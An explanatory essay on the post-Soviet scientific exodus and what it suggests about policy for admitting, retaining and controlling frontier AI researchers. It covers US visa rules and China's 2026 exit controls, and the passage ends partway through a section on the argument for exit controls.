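# The post-Soviet scientist exodus and what it shows about competition for AI researchers

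## The Soviet scientific exodus and why it is compared with AI

The post-Soviet scientific exodus was the departure of thousands of scientists from the Soviet Union and its successor states in the years around its dissolution in December 1991. Most went to Germany, Israel and the United States. Many more scientists stayed but gave up research, and Western governments feared that people who had built Soviet weapons would sell what they knew. Few other events have sent so many trained researchers abroad so suddenly, and economists and security scholars have studied this one closely. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments and companies now compete for the fairly small group of people who can build the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI. Arguments about these people depend on claims about how scientists and their knowledge move, and the Soviet exodus is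 one of the few cases in which scholars have measured that movement.

### Soviet science before 1991

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers, compared with 25.4% in North America, according to figures cited in *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). The state paid for nearly all Soviet science. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) describes three separate hierarchies. The Academy of Sciences, a network of several hundred institutes, did most of the fundamental research. Universities mainly taught. The institutes of the industrial and defence ministries, some of them in closed cities, were by far the largest branch, and military work took about three-quarters of all resources.

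Central authorities gave institutes block grants without peer review (the judging of proposals by other researchers in the field), so an institute's director had great power over who could do research and on what. In *Science in the New Russia* (2003), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Graham argues that this system worked fairly well where the scientists in charge were talented, as they often were in mathematics and theoretical physics, and poorly where they were not, as in biology for much of the Soviet period. In the late 1970s, the US National Academy of Sciences rated Soviet mathematics and physics as equal to any in the world.

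The Soviet system was also closed. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how Soviet authorities opened and read letters to and from American mathematicians. Scientists needed special permission to publish abroad, and anyone travelling to an international conference had to submit the full text of their talk for approval. The penalties were harshest from the 1940s to the mid-1950s, but the isolation began earlier. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and within the Soviet Union. The rules still applied decades later. When Victor Kac, who defected in 1977, wrote a paper with his former adviser in Moscow, they used Italian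 pseudonyms because the paper would have needed official clearance under their own names.

Soviet ideas did not easily reach American scientists either, and censorship was only part of the reason. American societies and publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but few people read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been in print since 1960.

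After seventy years of this, Soviet and American mathematicians were working on noticeably different topics. Borjas and Doran counted papers by field for the years 1984 to 1989. In integral equations, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one, although Americans published about three times as many papers overall. In statistics, they published 0.06 papers for every American one. Some of the gap arose because the Soviet state spent less on fields that needed equipment. Some of it was political. One American mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data. Much of the gap was accidental, as when Andrey Kolmogorov happened to work in Moscow and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who in turn opened up new fields.

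### The funding collapse

The all-union budget disappeared when the Soviet Union dissolved. The new Russian government had more urgent worries than research, and Dezhina and Graham point out that striking miners and discontented soldiers threatened it in a way that protesting physicists did not. Defence research quickly lost its support. Industry ordered less research just as the end of price controls made heat and electricity more expensive, and institute directors almost stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying salaries. Those salaries were so low that the $500 emergency grants the financier George Soros gave individual scientists in 1993 equalled roughly a year's pay.

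The official Russian statistics that Dezhina and Graham reproduce show how fast the decline was.

| Year | Allocations to civilian science, % of GNP | Research and development staff, % of 1990 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03 | 86.3 |
| 1993 | 0.49 | 67.7 |
| 1995 | 0.36 | 54.6 |
| 1997 | 0.43 | 48.1 |
| 1999 | 0.32 | 44.9 |

National output was also shrinking, so science funding fell further than these shares suggest. Dezhina and Graham estimate that since 1990 federal spending on civilian science had fallen about fivefold, and spending from all sources about threefold. Graham's 2003 essay has Russia's science budget falling roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The figures may differ because the larger one includes military research, but Graham does not specify whether it does. Some contraction was probably coming anyway. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International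 Science and Technology Center* (1996) argues that the Soviet leadership had expanded science beyond what the economy could sustain, encouraged by a bureaucracy that rewarded growth and did not know what its institutes cost.

### Three flows under one name

People called the result a "brain drain", a phrase that covers three things that should be considered separately: emigration, leaving science for other work, and selling weapons expertise.

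Emigration moved scientists to other countries, often into better laboratories, whereas those who left science stopped using their training, wherever they lived. Harley Balzer, a Georgetown University specialist on Russian science, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Brain Drain Flows Directly Into U.S. Science Talent Reservoir* (1995) that a scientist who moves to America and keeps working is not a loss, while one who quits to sell ice cream from a kiosk is. This distinction applies to science worldwide, since Russia lost the work of both.

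Far more scientists left science for other work in Russia than emigrated. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated, ten moved to a different sector of the Russian economy. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Schweitzer, who had worked on American projects to find civilian research for Soviet weapons specialists, says that more than 95% of the researchers looking for new professions stayed in Russia. A memo from the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of those who had left Russian science were seeking permanent jobs abroad. The three figures roughly agree, but they may not be independent, and nobody surveyed the whole country. Official staff lists are unreliable because many researchers, some of whom Russians called "ghost members", stayed on their institutes' lists while earning their living elsewhere.

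The two flows also overlapped, since many people emigrated and then left science. About 70% of those who emigrated around 1990, mostly well-known scientists, continued their scientific careers, compared with only 20 to 40% of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, when the outflow peaked.

A weapons scientist could sell his expertise without emigrating or changing jobs. A missile engineer could pass on what he knew during an officially approved trip of a few weeks, or without leaving his own city. In the early 1990s the usual estimate in Washington was that about 500 people were in a position to do this: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists, and 100 who worked on chemical and biological weapons. Schweitzer thought this far too low because it counted only people able to lead a weapons programme. In his view, most governments of concern already had such leaders and wanted specialists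 and engineers to fill in the details. He put the number with useful skills at about 60,000, half of them from the aerospace industry. By his account few had sold secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

### How many left

The best count covers only mathematicians. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians using the records of the American Mathematical Society, which gives each author of a mathematics paper a unique number. Of these, 1,051 (just under 9%) emigrated after the collapse, including 336 who went to the United States. Borjas and Doran classed mathematicians as émigrés if their most frequent address on papers after 1992 was outside the former Soviet Union, so the count misses those who stopped publishing after they left.

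Before 1992, the mathematicians who later moved to the United States had published an average of ten more papers each than those who stayed in the former Soviet Union. The departure of 9% of mathematicians therefore took away more than 9% of the research output, and a group of 336 could have a noticeable effect among some 29,000 American mathematicians.

Estimates of the exodus beyond mathematics vary widely. For Russia alone, estimates of the researchers who went abroad between 1993 and 1996 run from about 7,000 to between 30,000 and 40,000. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, calls such estimates "almost meaningless". Figures from the 2000 US census, cited in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014), suggest that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s. Yet when Ganguli traced Russian authors from the leading Soviet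 journals to American addresses, she found only 809 who arrived between 1992 and 2002. The two counts are compatible because the census includes engineers and people who never publish, while her sample consists of working scientists with a record in good journals.

Including engineers changes the count even more in Israel, which admitted more than 900,000 Russian-speaking immigrants in about a decade. *Israel Hits Rich Seam in Ex-Soviet Immigrants* (Stone, 1999) reports that more than 13,000 of the arrivals since 1989 were scientists. *Absorbing Soviet Scientists*, a Technion Canada page about Israel's main technical university, gives 11,000 scientists and another 58,000 engineers for the 1990s, so counting both groups makes the total six times as large. Many of these people never found work in their fields. Others went first to Israel or Germany and later moved to the United States, so they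 could easily be counted twice.

Temporary work also complicates the counts. In 1997 and 1998 about 1,000 researchers a year left Russia for good, but another 4,000 to 5,000 a year were working abroad on contracts, and some of those went home. Together, the counts suggest that tens of thousands of people with scientific training left during the decade, but that far fewer, probably a few thousand, continued to do publishable research abroad. Arguments about scientific output should use the smaller number.

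### Why economists call it a natural experiment

Measuring what immigrant scientists do for a country is hard because they choose where to go. If they head for fields and cities that are already thriving, output there will rise after they arrive, but it would have risen anyway. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people more than others, so that the less affected group shows roughly what would have happened without the event.

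The Soviet collapse suits this use for two reasons. First, it came as a surprise. Borjas and Doran quote the historian Walter Laqueur as saying that most people inside the Soviet Union thought the system would never essentially change, and that the optimists expected change to take decades or generations. Western experts were no better at predicting the collapse. An American mathematician choosing a specialty in 1980 therefore did not take future Soviet colleagues or rivals into account.

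The influx also affected American mathematicians very unevenly. Those who worked on integral equations suddenly faced many new theorems and experts, while those who worked in statistics hardly noticed a change. *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) uses mathematicians in fields where the Soviets had done little as a benchmark for those in fields where the Soviets had done a lot. If the two groups followed similar paths before 1990 and diverged afterwards, the Soviet arrivals are the likely cause.

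The experiment is imperfect, though. Borders, post, telephones and journals all opened at about the same time, so an American in a field with a lot of Soviet research had new papers to read and new competition for journal pages even if no émigré joined his department. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990, and only part of that increase can be due to people moving. The émigrés were also not a random sample. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli compared émigrés with stayers among more than 15,000 Russian scientists and found that the émigrés were younger, more often male and more productive.

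### Spillover, crowding out and the two kinds of knowledge

The Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin, who held a teaching post at Harvard from 1989 to 1991, illustrates both of the effects that economists look for. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. In 1990 he told the *New York Times* that he had tried Reshetikhin and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on problems of that type. This is a spillover, a gain in one researcher's output that comes from another's presence or ideas. Reshetikhin's post at Harvard illustrates the other effect, crowding out, which is the loss of output among existing researchers when newcomers compete with them for jobs, money, journal space or attention. Where the number of posts is fixed, a job that goes to a newcomer is one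 that somebody else does not get. In the 1991–92 hiring season, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of all new mathematics faculty in the American Mathematical Society's survey. Borjas and Doran concluded that crowding out was the stronger effect in mathematics.

How much a country gains by admitting a scientist, rather than just reading the scientist's papers, depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Codified knowledge is written down, for example in a journal proof, a blueprint or computer code. Anyone with access can use it, at least in principle, though the radiation belt shows that access may be worth little if nobody looks. Tacit knowledge is the know-how of people and teams, which is hard to write down and mostly learned by working alongside those who have it. Schweitzer's weapons engineers had this kind of knowledge. Many governments could hire well-trained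 physicists, some with degrees from American universities, but they had nobody who had spent years building and testing real weapons.

That lack is why Western governments worried about people as well as stolen materials. They feared proliferation, the spread of dangerous weapons, or of the materials and knowledge to make them, to more states or groups. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet experts in rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons, all willing to work in any country that needed them and would pay. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had taken up the offer.

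### The three questions for AI policy

The comparison with AI is meant to inform three decisions, one of which is whom to admit. A government that admits foreign AI researchers is counting on spillovers, while one that restricts them may worry that they will crowd out domestic researchers or take knowledge home with them.

The comparison also raises the question of how a country can keep its researchers. It can pay and equip them well, or it can stop them from leaving, as the Soviet Union did for most of its history. About ten Russian scientists abandoned research for each one who emigrated, which gives some reason to ask which departures a retention policy should try to prevent.

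The last question is whether governments should control AI expertise as they try to control the knowledge of weapons designers. The answer depends partly on how dangerous the expertise is and partly on how much of it is tacit. Restricting a frontier AI researcher's movements will achieve little if most of what they know is already in papers and code. But if a rival could get most of that knowledge only by hiring the researcher, both restrictions on movement and good job offers could have a real effect.

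## Two views on admitting foreign AI researchers

The debate over admitting foreign AI researchers takes place mostly in the United States, which attracts more of them than any other country, and much of it concerns people from China. Nearly everyone would admit some researchers and refuse others. The two sides disagree about how easy entry should be and which risks are worth taking to recruit scarce researchers.

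### The case for openness

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) make this case in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They call the American pool of research and engineering talent the best in the world and one of the country's strongest long-term advantages in AI. China supplied much of that pool. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend research grants and dependable visas to attract foreign graduate students. They also want more investment in American high schools, so they do not treat recruitment as a substitute for training Americans.

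Admitting a researcher can also keep that person from working for a rival. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, counts the ability to attract and keep foreign talent among the greatest American advantages in the AI competition with China. On this view, the United States gains a researcher and China loses one when a Chinese scientist settles in California.

Immigrant researchers also teach. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 87 Chinese-educated researchers who were still at American institutions in 2025, and 40 of them were university professors. This argument draws on the broader claim that skilled newcomers produce spillovers, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the economists Jones and Romer.

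Employers and universities have more practical reasons for admitting foreign researchers. In October 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued to stop a new $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visas. It argued that the fee threatened American competitiveness, according to Envoy Global's employer guide, *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee*. A group of states also sued, arguing that the fee would make it much harder for public universities and health systems to recruit and keep skilled staff, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

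### The case for restriction

President Trump created the fee in a September 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025). He argued that skilled-worker visas were meant to add skills the country lacked, but that employers had used them to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign staff. He also argued that this discouraged young Americans from careers in science and technology, so both sides say they are protecting the next generation of researchers.

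Trump's main complaint was about information technology companies that outsource routine work, which has little in common with frontier AI research. Borjas and Doran found a closer parallel in American mathematics, where the crowding out happened among elite researchers. They accept that newcomers bring useful ideas, but say the benefit of those ideas doesn't necessarily outweigh the extra competition.

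The other arguments for restriction are about security. In May 2020 Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. He argued that Chinese authorities used some students to collect intellectual property and could easily co-opt researchers with links to the army. A researcher could be a risk without being disloyal, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and someone with family in China may find it hard to refuse.

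Researchers can also take home what they have lawfully learned. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of leading figures in Chinese AI who had trained or worked at American institutions. One was Harry Shum, a former Microsoft robotics expert with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, who now works with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Another was Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and once worked for Facebook and Microsoft Research Asia. Such careers show that American training reaches Chinese laboratories, but American visa rules control only part of that training. Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing, so Wang needed no American visa to learn there.

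A security policy that casts suspicion on innocent researchers may make them want to leave, and so send more knowledge abroad than it protects. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of well-publicised indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

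### Two trade-secret cases

Supporters of restriction have in mind cases like that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China.

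Anthony Levandowski's case involved no foreign recruiter. He left a senior engineering job in Google's self-driving car programme to found a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

In both cases the evidence concerned copied files. Limits on downloading and better monitoring might have stopped either man. An entry control (a rule limiting which foreign researchers may come, work or stay) could have stopped only Ding, and only by also keeping out many honest engineers. Two convictions cannot show which group of employees is more likely to steal. That would require knowing the number of thefts per researcher in each group, and court records are a poor guide to that because prosecutors choose which suspects to investigate.

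### Where AI researchers trained and where they work

The best-known figures come from the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. It studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions, and used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. For 2019 it picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and traced their 675 authors. It repeated the study for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang report most of the results below, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the last figure for 2022.

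| Authors of sampled NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Of those at American institutions, took their first degree in China | 27% | 38% |

The last row shows that Chinese graduates rose from 27% to 38% of the authors at American institutions, so in one sense these institutions came to depend more on them. But American institutions' share of all authors fell from 59% to 42%, so Chinese graduates at American institutions made up about 16% of all authors in both years. The growth in Chinese-educated authors was in China. American institutions had 56% of these authors in 2019 and, by the same arithmetic, about a third in 2022.

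Most Chinese AI researchers who come to the United States stay. CSET found that 91% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in AI were still in the country five years after graduating. That figure covers graduates through 2018, before the worst of the recent tension between the two countries. To see whether the pattern had lasted, Sheehan and Zhuang returned to the 2019 Paulson sample, in which 100 authors had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American ones, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

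With only 100 people, chance could easily shift the 87% several points either way. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed. The sample still shows no sign of a mass return, which would have been visible despite these limits.

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are free to download, and many American start-ups now build on them and other Chinese models, so the United States gets some of the benefit of Yang's work. But his case shows that a country can keep most of its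 foreign researchers and still suffer a serious loss to a rival.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives more recent figures on movement. It uses records from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. Zeki counted about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which came second. Zeki leaves out talent in China, so the data cannot show how many researchers China gained.

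The most quoted finding, from Stanford HAI, is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The chapter on this data charts net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so the 89% probably refers to net flow. A modest rise in departures can cut net flow sharply even if arrivals hardly change. The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These are twelve-month rolling averages and appear to be monthly, which would mean that the annual gain shrank from about 3,900 people to about 310.

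That is a steep fall, though more researchers still enter the United States than leave it (Fortune, 2026). No other country in the data replaced it as the main destination. None had a net gain of more than about five people a month in 2025, and Canada, which had attracted many researchers around 2020, was losing about seven. Apart from those who went to China, researchers who would once have moved to the United States seem mostly to have stayed where they were.

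People enter all these datasets mainly through their published work, and frontier AI companies publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI counted 19 papers from industry among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six among those of 2024, while industry's share of notable new models kept growing. Someone who joins a frontier company and stops publishing may drop out of the data. The figures therefore describe AI research in general better than they describe the few thousand people who build the most capable models.

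### American entry rules in late 2026

The main route for skilled workers is the H-1B visa. An employer must sponsor the applicant, who needs specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more. JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) puts the main annual limit at 65,000 and names technology companies as the biggest users. Another 20,000 visas go to people with advanced degrees from American universities, and universities can hire outside the limit.

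Trump's proclamation added a $100,000 payment for each new H-1B worker coming from abroad. The Secretary of Homeland Security could waive it in the national interest, but the immigration service said it would grant waivers only in "extraordinarily rare" cases. The fee did not apply to extensions, or to foreign students already in the United States who changed to an H-1B. Most of the Chinese researchers in the stay-rate studies came as students, so many people like them would have been exempt from the fee, which applied to scientists hired directly from abroad. A frontier AI company could probably afford the fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher would have had to pay more than the researcher's typical annual salary.

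Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal district court in Washington upheld it, ruling that Congress had given the president broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The appeals court there agreed to hear the case quickly (National Law Review, *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*, 2026). In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled the fee unlawful in the suit by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). One of the court's reasons, according to Clark Hill, was that Congress had not clearly authorised the president to impose such a fee.

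In November 2026 the government was not collecting the money, but it had appealed. Envoy Global reported that Trump had extended the underlying entry restriction to September 2027. An employer making an offer to someone abroad therefore could not be sure what the hire would cost.

The government has also changed how it chooses among applicants when they outnumber the visas. Until 2026 it drew names at random. Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, an application at the highest of four wage levels enters the draw four times, and one at the lowest level enters once. This should help frontier AI companies, which pay very well, and hurt start-ups and new graduates. It also partly addresses Trump's complaint about cheap labour without reducing the number of visas.

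Top researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. It has no annual limit and no lottery, and the fee never applied to it. Applicants must show evidence such as major awards, influential publications or very high pay, so the visa suits established scientists better than promising students.

When Trump signed the proclamation, foreign graduates in science and engineering could work for up to three years on their student visas, which gave employers several chances to enter them in the H-1B draw. Chinese students have had reason to doubt that this route will stay open. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the uncertainty to 2018, when officials began to restrict student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. In May 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including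 those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

### Rival offers

Other governments have tried to take advantage of this uncertainty. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese organisation. The European Union announced Choose Europe, a €500 million programme for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers from abroad, and Britain set up a £54 million fund to bring in leading scientists and their teams. None of these schemes is only for AI, and most began too late to much affect the 2025 migration figures.

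For Chinese researchers, interesting work at home may matter more than any visa. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China offered few opportunities to do leading AI research five or ten years ago. Chinese companies and universities now train frontier models, so researchers can do that work without moving abroad or working in a second language. American employers still have far more money. Fortune reports that private investment in AI in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

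### The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992

In October 1992 the US Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which offered permanent residence to up to 750 scientists and engineers from the former Soviet Union, not counting their spouses and children. Applicants had to have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or be working on defence projects in those fields. They did not need a job offer. The visas came out of an existing quota for skilled immigrants, so the Act did not raise the total number of places.

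The law's purpose was to keep weapons expertise from hostile governments. Senator Brown, whose statements the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) used as a guide to the law, said that it covered scientists who "have specialized in weapons of mass destruction". The INS's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995) says that a medical researcher who had developed an agent usable in biological warfare might qualify, but that an engineer at a nuclear power station would not unless he could show expertise that clearly applied to weapons.

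Applicants found this hard to prove. They needed written testimony from two recognised experts or from an American official, but Soviet defence work was still secret, and people who revealed details could face punishment. Officials heard that censorship kept some of the best-qualified scientists from documenting their work. Unqualified applicants submitted letters that credited them with weapons expertise. In 1995, a year before the programme expired, the service relaxed the rules to allow a favourable report from another agency, such as the Defense Department or the CIA, in place of the testimony.

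USCIS (2005), the agency that took over this work, reported in a rule with the same title that about 300 of the 750 visas went unused. Roughly 450 scientists therefore came under the Act in four years. Congress revived the programme in 2002 and raised the limit to 950, which left about 500 places. USCIS admitted that the old documents had often been difficult to obtain and assess, and it replaced them with a letter from the State Department office that dealt with weapons proliferation. The rule took effect in May 2005, more than halfway through the programme's second four-year term.

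The Act accounted for only a small part of the wider exodus. Streeter's *Major Declines in Admissions of Immigrant Scientists and Engineers* counts 23,534 scientists and engineers from all countries who received permanent visas in 1993. The Los Angeles Times reported that 218,561 Soviet citizens of all occupations immigrated legally between 1983 and 1993. Most Soviet scientists in America must have come by ordinary routes, as refugees, relatives or employees. The Act's 750 places would have covered all 500 weapons experts in Washington's usual estimate, but only about 1% of the 60,000 people whom Schweitzer thought had useful skills.

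The Act rested on the same reasoning as the modern case for openness. Eisner, in *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, described scientists who had done secret military research and were seeking even entry-level jobs in the United States. He argued that hiring them would add to American output and help prevent proliferation at modest cost. Sensitive expertise was a reason to admit a scientist in 1992, but since 2020 security rules have treated a connection with Chinese military research as a reason to keep one out.

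This need not be inconsistent. In 1992 Washington feared that scientists would sell their skills to a third country because their own government could no longer pay them. China is itself the rival, and it can both pay its researchers and put pressure on them. A newcomer from China is therefore more likely to be working for the home government. But a researcher whom the United States turns away can also find a well-funded laboratory at home, which few Soviet physicists could do in 1992.

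### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much a government owes its own graduates, and partly about what happens when a researcher is allowed in or kept out. Supporters of openness expect a newcomer to make colleagues more productive, while supporters of restriction expect the newcomer to take a post, a grant or computing time that somebody already there would have used about as well. Supporters of openness also expect foreign professors to help train more Americans, while supporters of restriction expect competition from foreign graduates to persuade Americans to study something else.

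Most Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States before 2020 have stayed, which neither side can easily dispute. The two sides can disagree about whether those arriving now will also stay, and about how much damage a few departures can cause. That damage depends on what people like Yang Zhilin learned in America that they could not have learned from published papers or from colleagues in Beijing.

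The claim that admission denies talent to a rival rests on a guess about what the researcher would otherwise have done. A researcher refused a visa might join a Chinese laboratory, move to Europe or leave research altogether. The security argument against admission also requires evidence that foreign researchers are more likely than others to pass on secrets, and that excluding them would prevent more theft than protecting the files.

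## Keeping AI researchers at home by funding or exit controls

A country can recruit foreign researchers and still fall behind if its own researchers leave. Governments try to keep their researchers through retention programmes, which offer grants, pay or facilities, and exit controls, which limit who may travel or emigrate. China uses both. Less than a year after opening the K visa to young foreign scientists, it issued new rules on which of its citizens may not leave.

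### China's exit regulation

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the regulation on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of it deals with safety warnings for tourists, false statements in visa applications and the agencies that arrange travel documents, which have little to do with technology.

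Article 4, the part that matters to researchers, gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table lists them as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
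| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

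The rules an AI researcher is most likely to break are those on technology, the only ones for which Article 4 sets no maximum ban.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress the limits of this power. They say that officials must find that the person broke a rule and cannot bar someone merely for their occupation or employer, and that the regulation does not require citizens in general to ask permission to travel. The Japanese export-control body CISTEC reads the power more broadly. In its briefing on the regulation, *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it says Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for a ban wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The regulation's wording on technology supports Song and Guan, but the dispute may make little practical difference because an older law already lets State Council departments stop a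 citizen whose departure may endanger national security, even without a violation.

The technology rules also cover tacit knowledge, so it is easy to break them without carrying any files. Song and Guan warn companies that remote access, cloud storage and even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They advise a legal check before a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and they list AI among the fields that need particular care. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, by the Oxford researcher Alexander Yen for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes separate rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026. When China forbids companies to export a technology, these rules restrict sending technical staff abroad and giving guidance or training across borders.

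Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must notify the person in writing of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and of how to challenge it. The authority can withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone barred for endangering technological security could easily fall under that exception and might learn of the ban only at the airport.

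### Travel approval at private companies

Leading AI staff at private companies reportedly face a stricter system, which is not in the regulation. Information about it comes mainly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

The restrictions seem to have grown in stages. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of data leaks and poaching (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). Some staff at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, then had to hand in their passports. In May 2026 unnamed sources said that government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign travel by important AI staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private firms (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). They included founders, researchers and executives,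 reportedly chosen for their relevance to national technology priorities and not just their job titles (Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

In September Bloomberg reported that the system had been extended to some families. According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The rule is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of all restricted staff. Sources expected the authorities to add more people over time.

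*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that Beijing has held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years. The focus on AI and the extension to private business are new. The approval system also reverses the default in the published regulation. Under Article 4, a citizen may travel unless an authority finds a violation and imposes a ban, whereas a researcher who needs approval cannot leave until an agency agrees to the trip, even if they have done nothing wrong. The government has not published how many people need approval or how often it refuses.

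### The Manus case

Manus is a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Two Chinese nationals founded it in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American investment restrictions and partly to reach foreign markets, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

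Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving China in March 2026. In April they ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and Nusca reports that they stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. By late September Meta had started to separate the two companies' operations and data systems.

Moving to Singapore put Manus outside China, but its founders were still Chinese citizens and the authorities could hold them when they were in the country. They did so about six months before the new regulation took effect, so Beijing evidently did not need it. Acting late also limits what Beijing can undo. Meta can return the company and delete its data, but its engineers will remember whatever they learned from Manus staff while the two businesses were joined.

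The Manus deal worried officials, but 黃 notes that there is no evidence that it directly led to the wider travel restrictions on AI staff and their families. The advice against American travel came nine months before the deal.

### The argument for exit controls

Chinese officials say they need the technology rules because some people have left the country and then illegally transferred technology abroad. They gave this reason in official answers republished by Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service.

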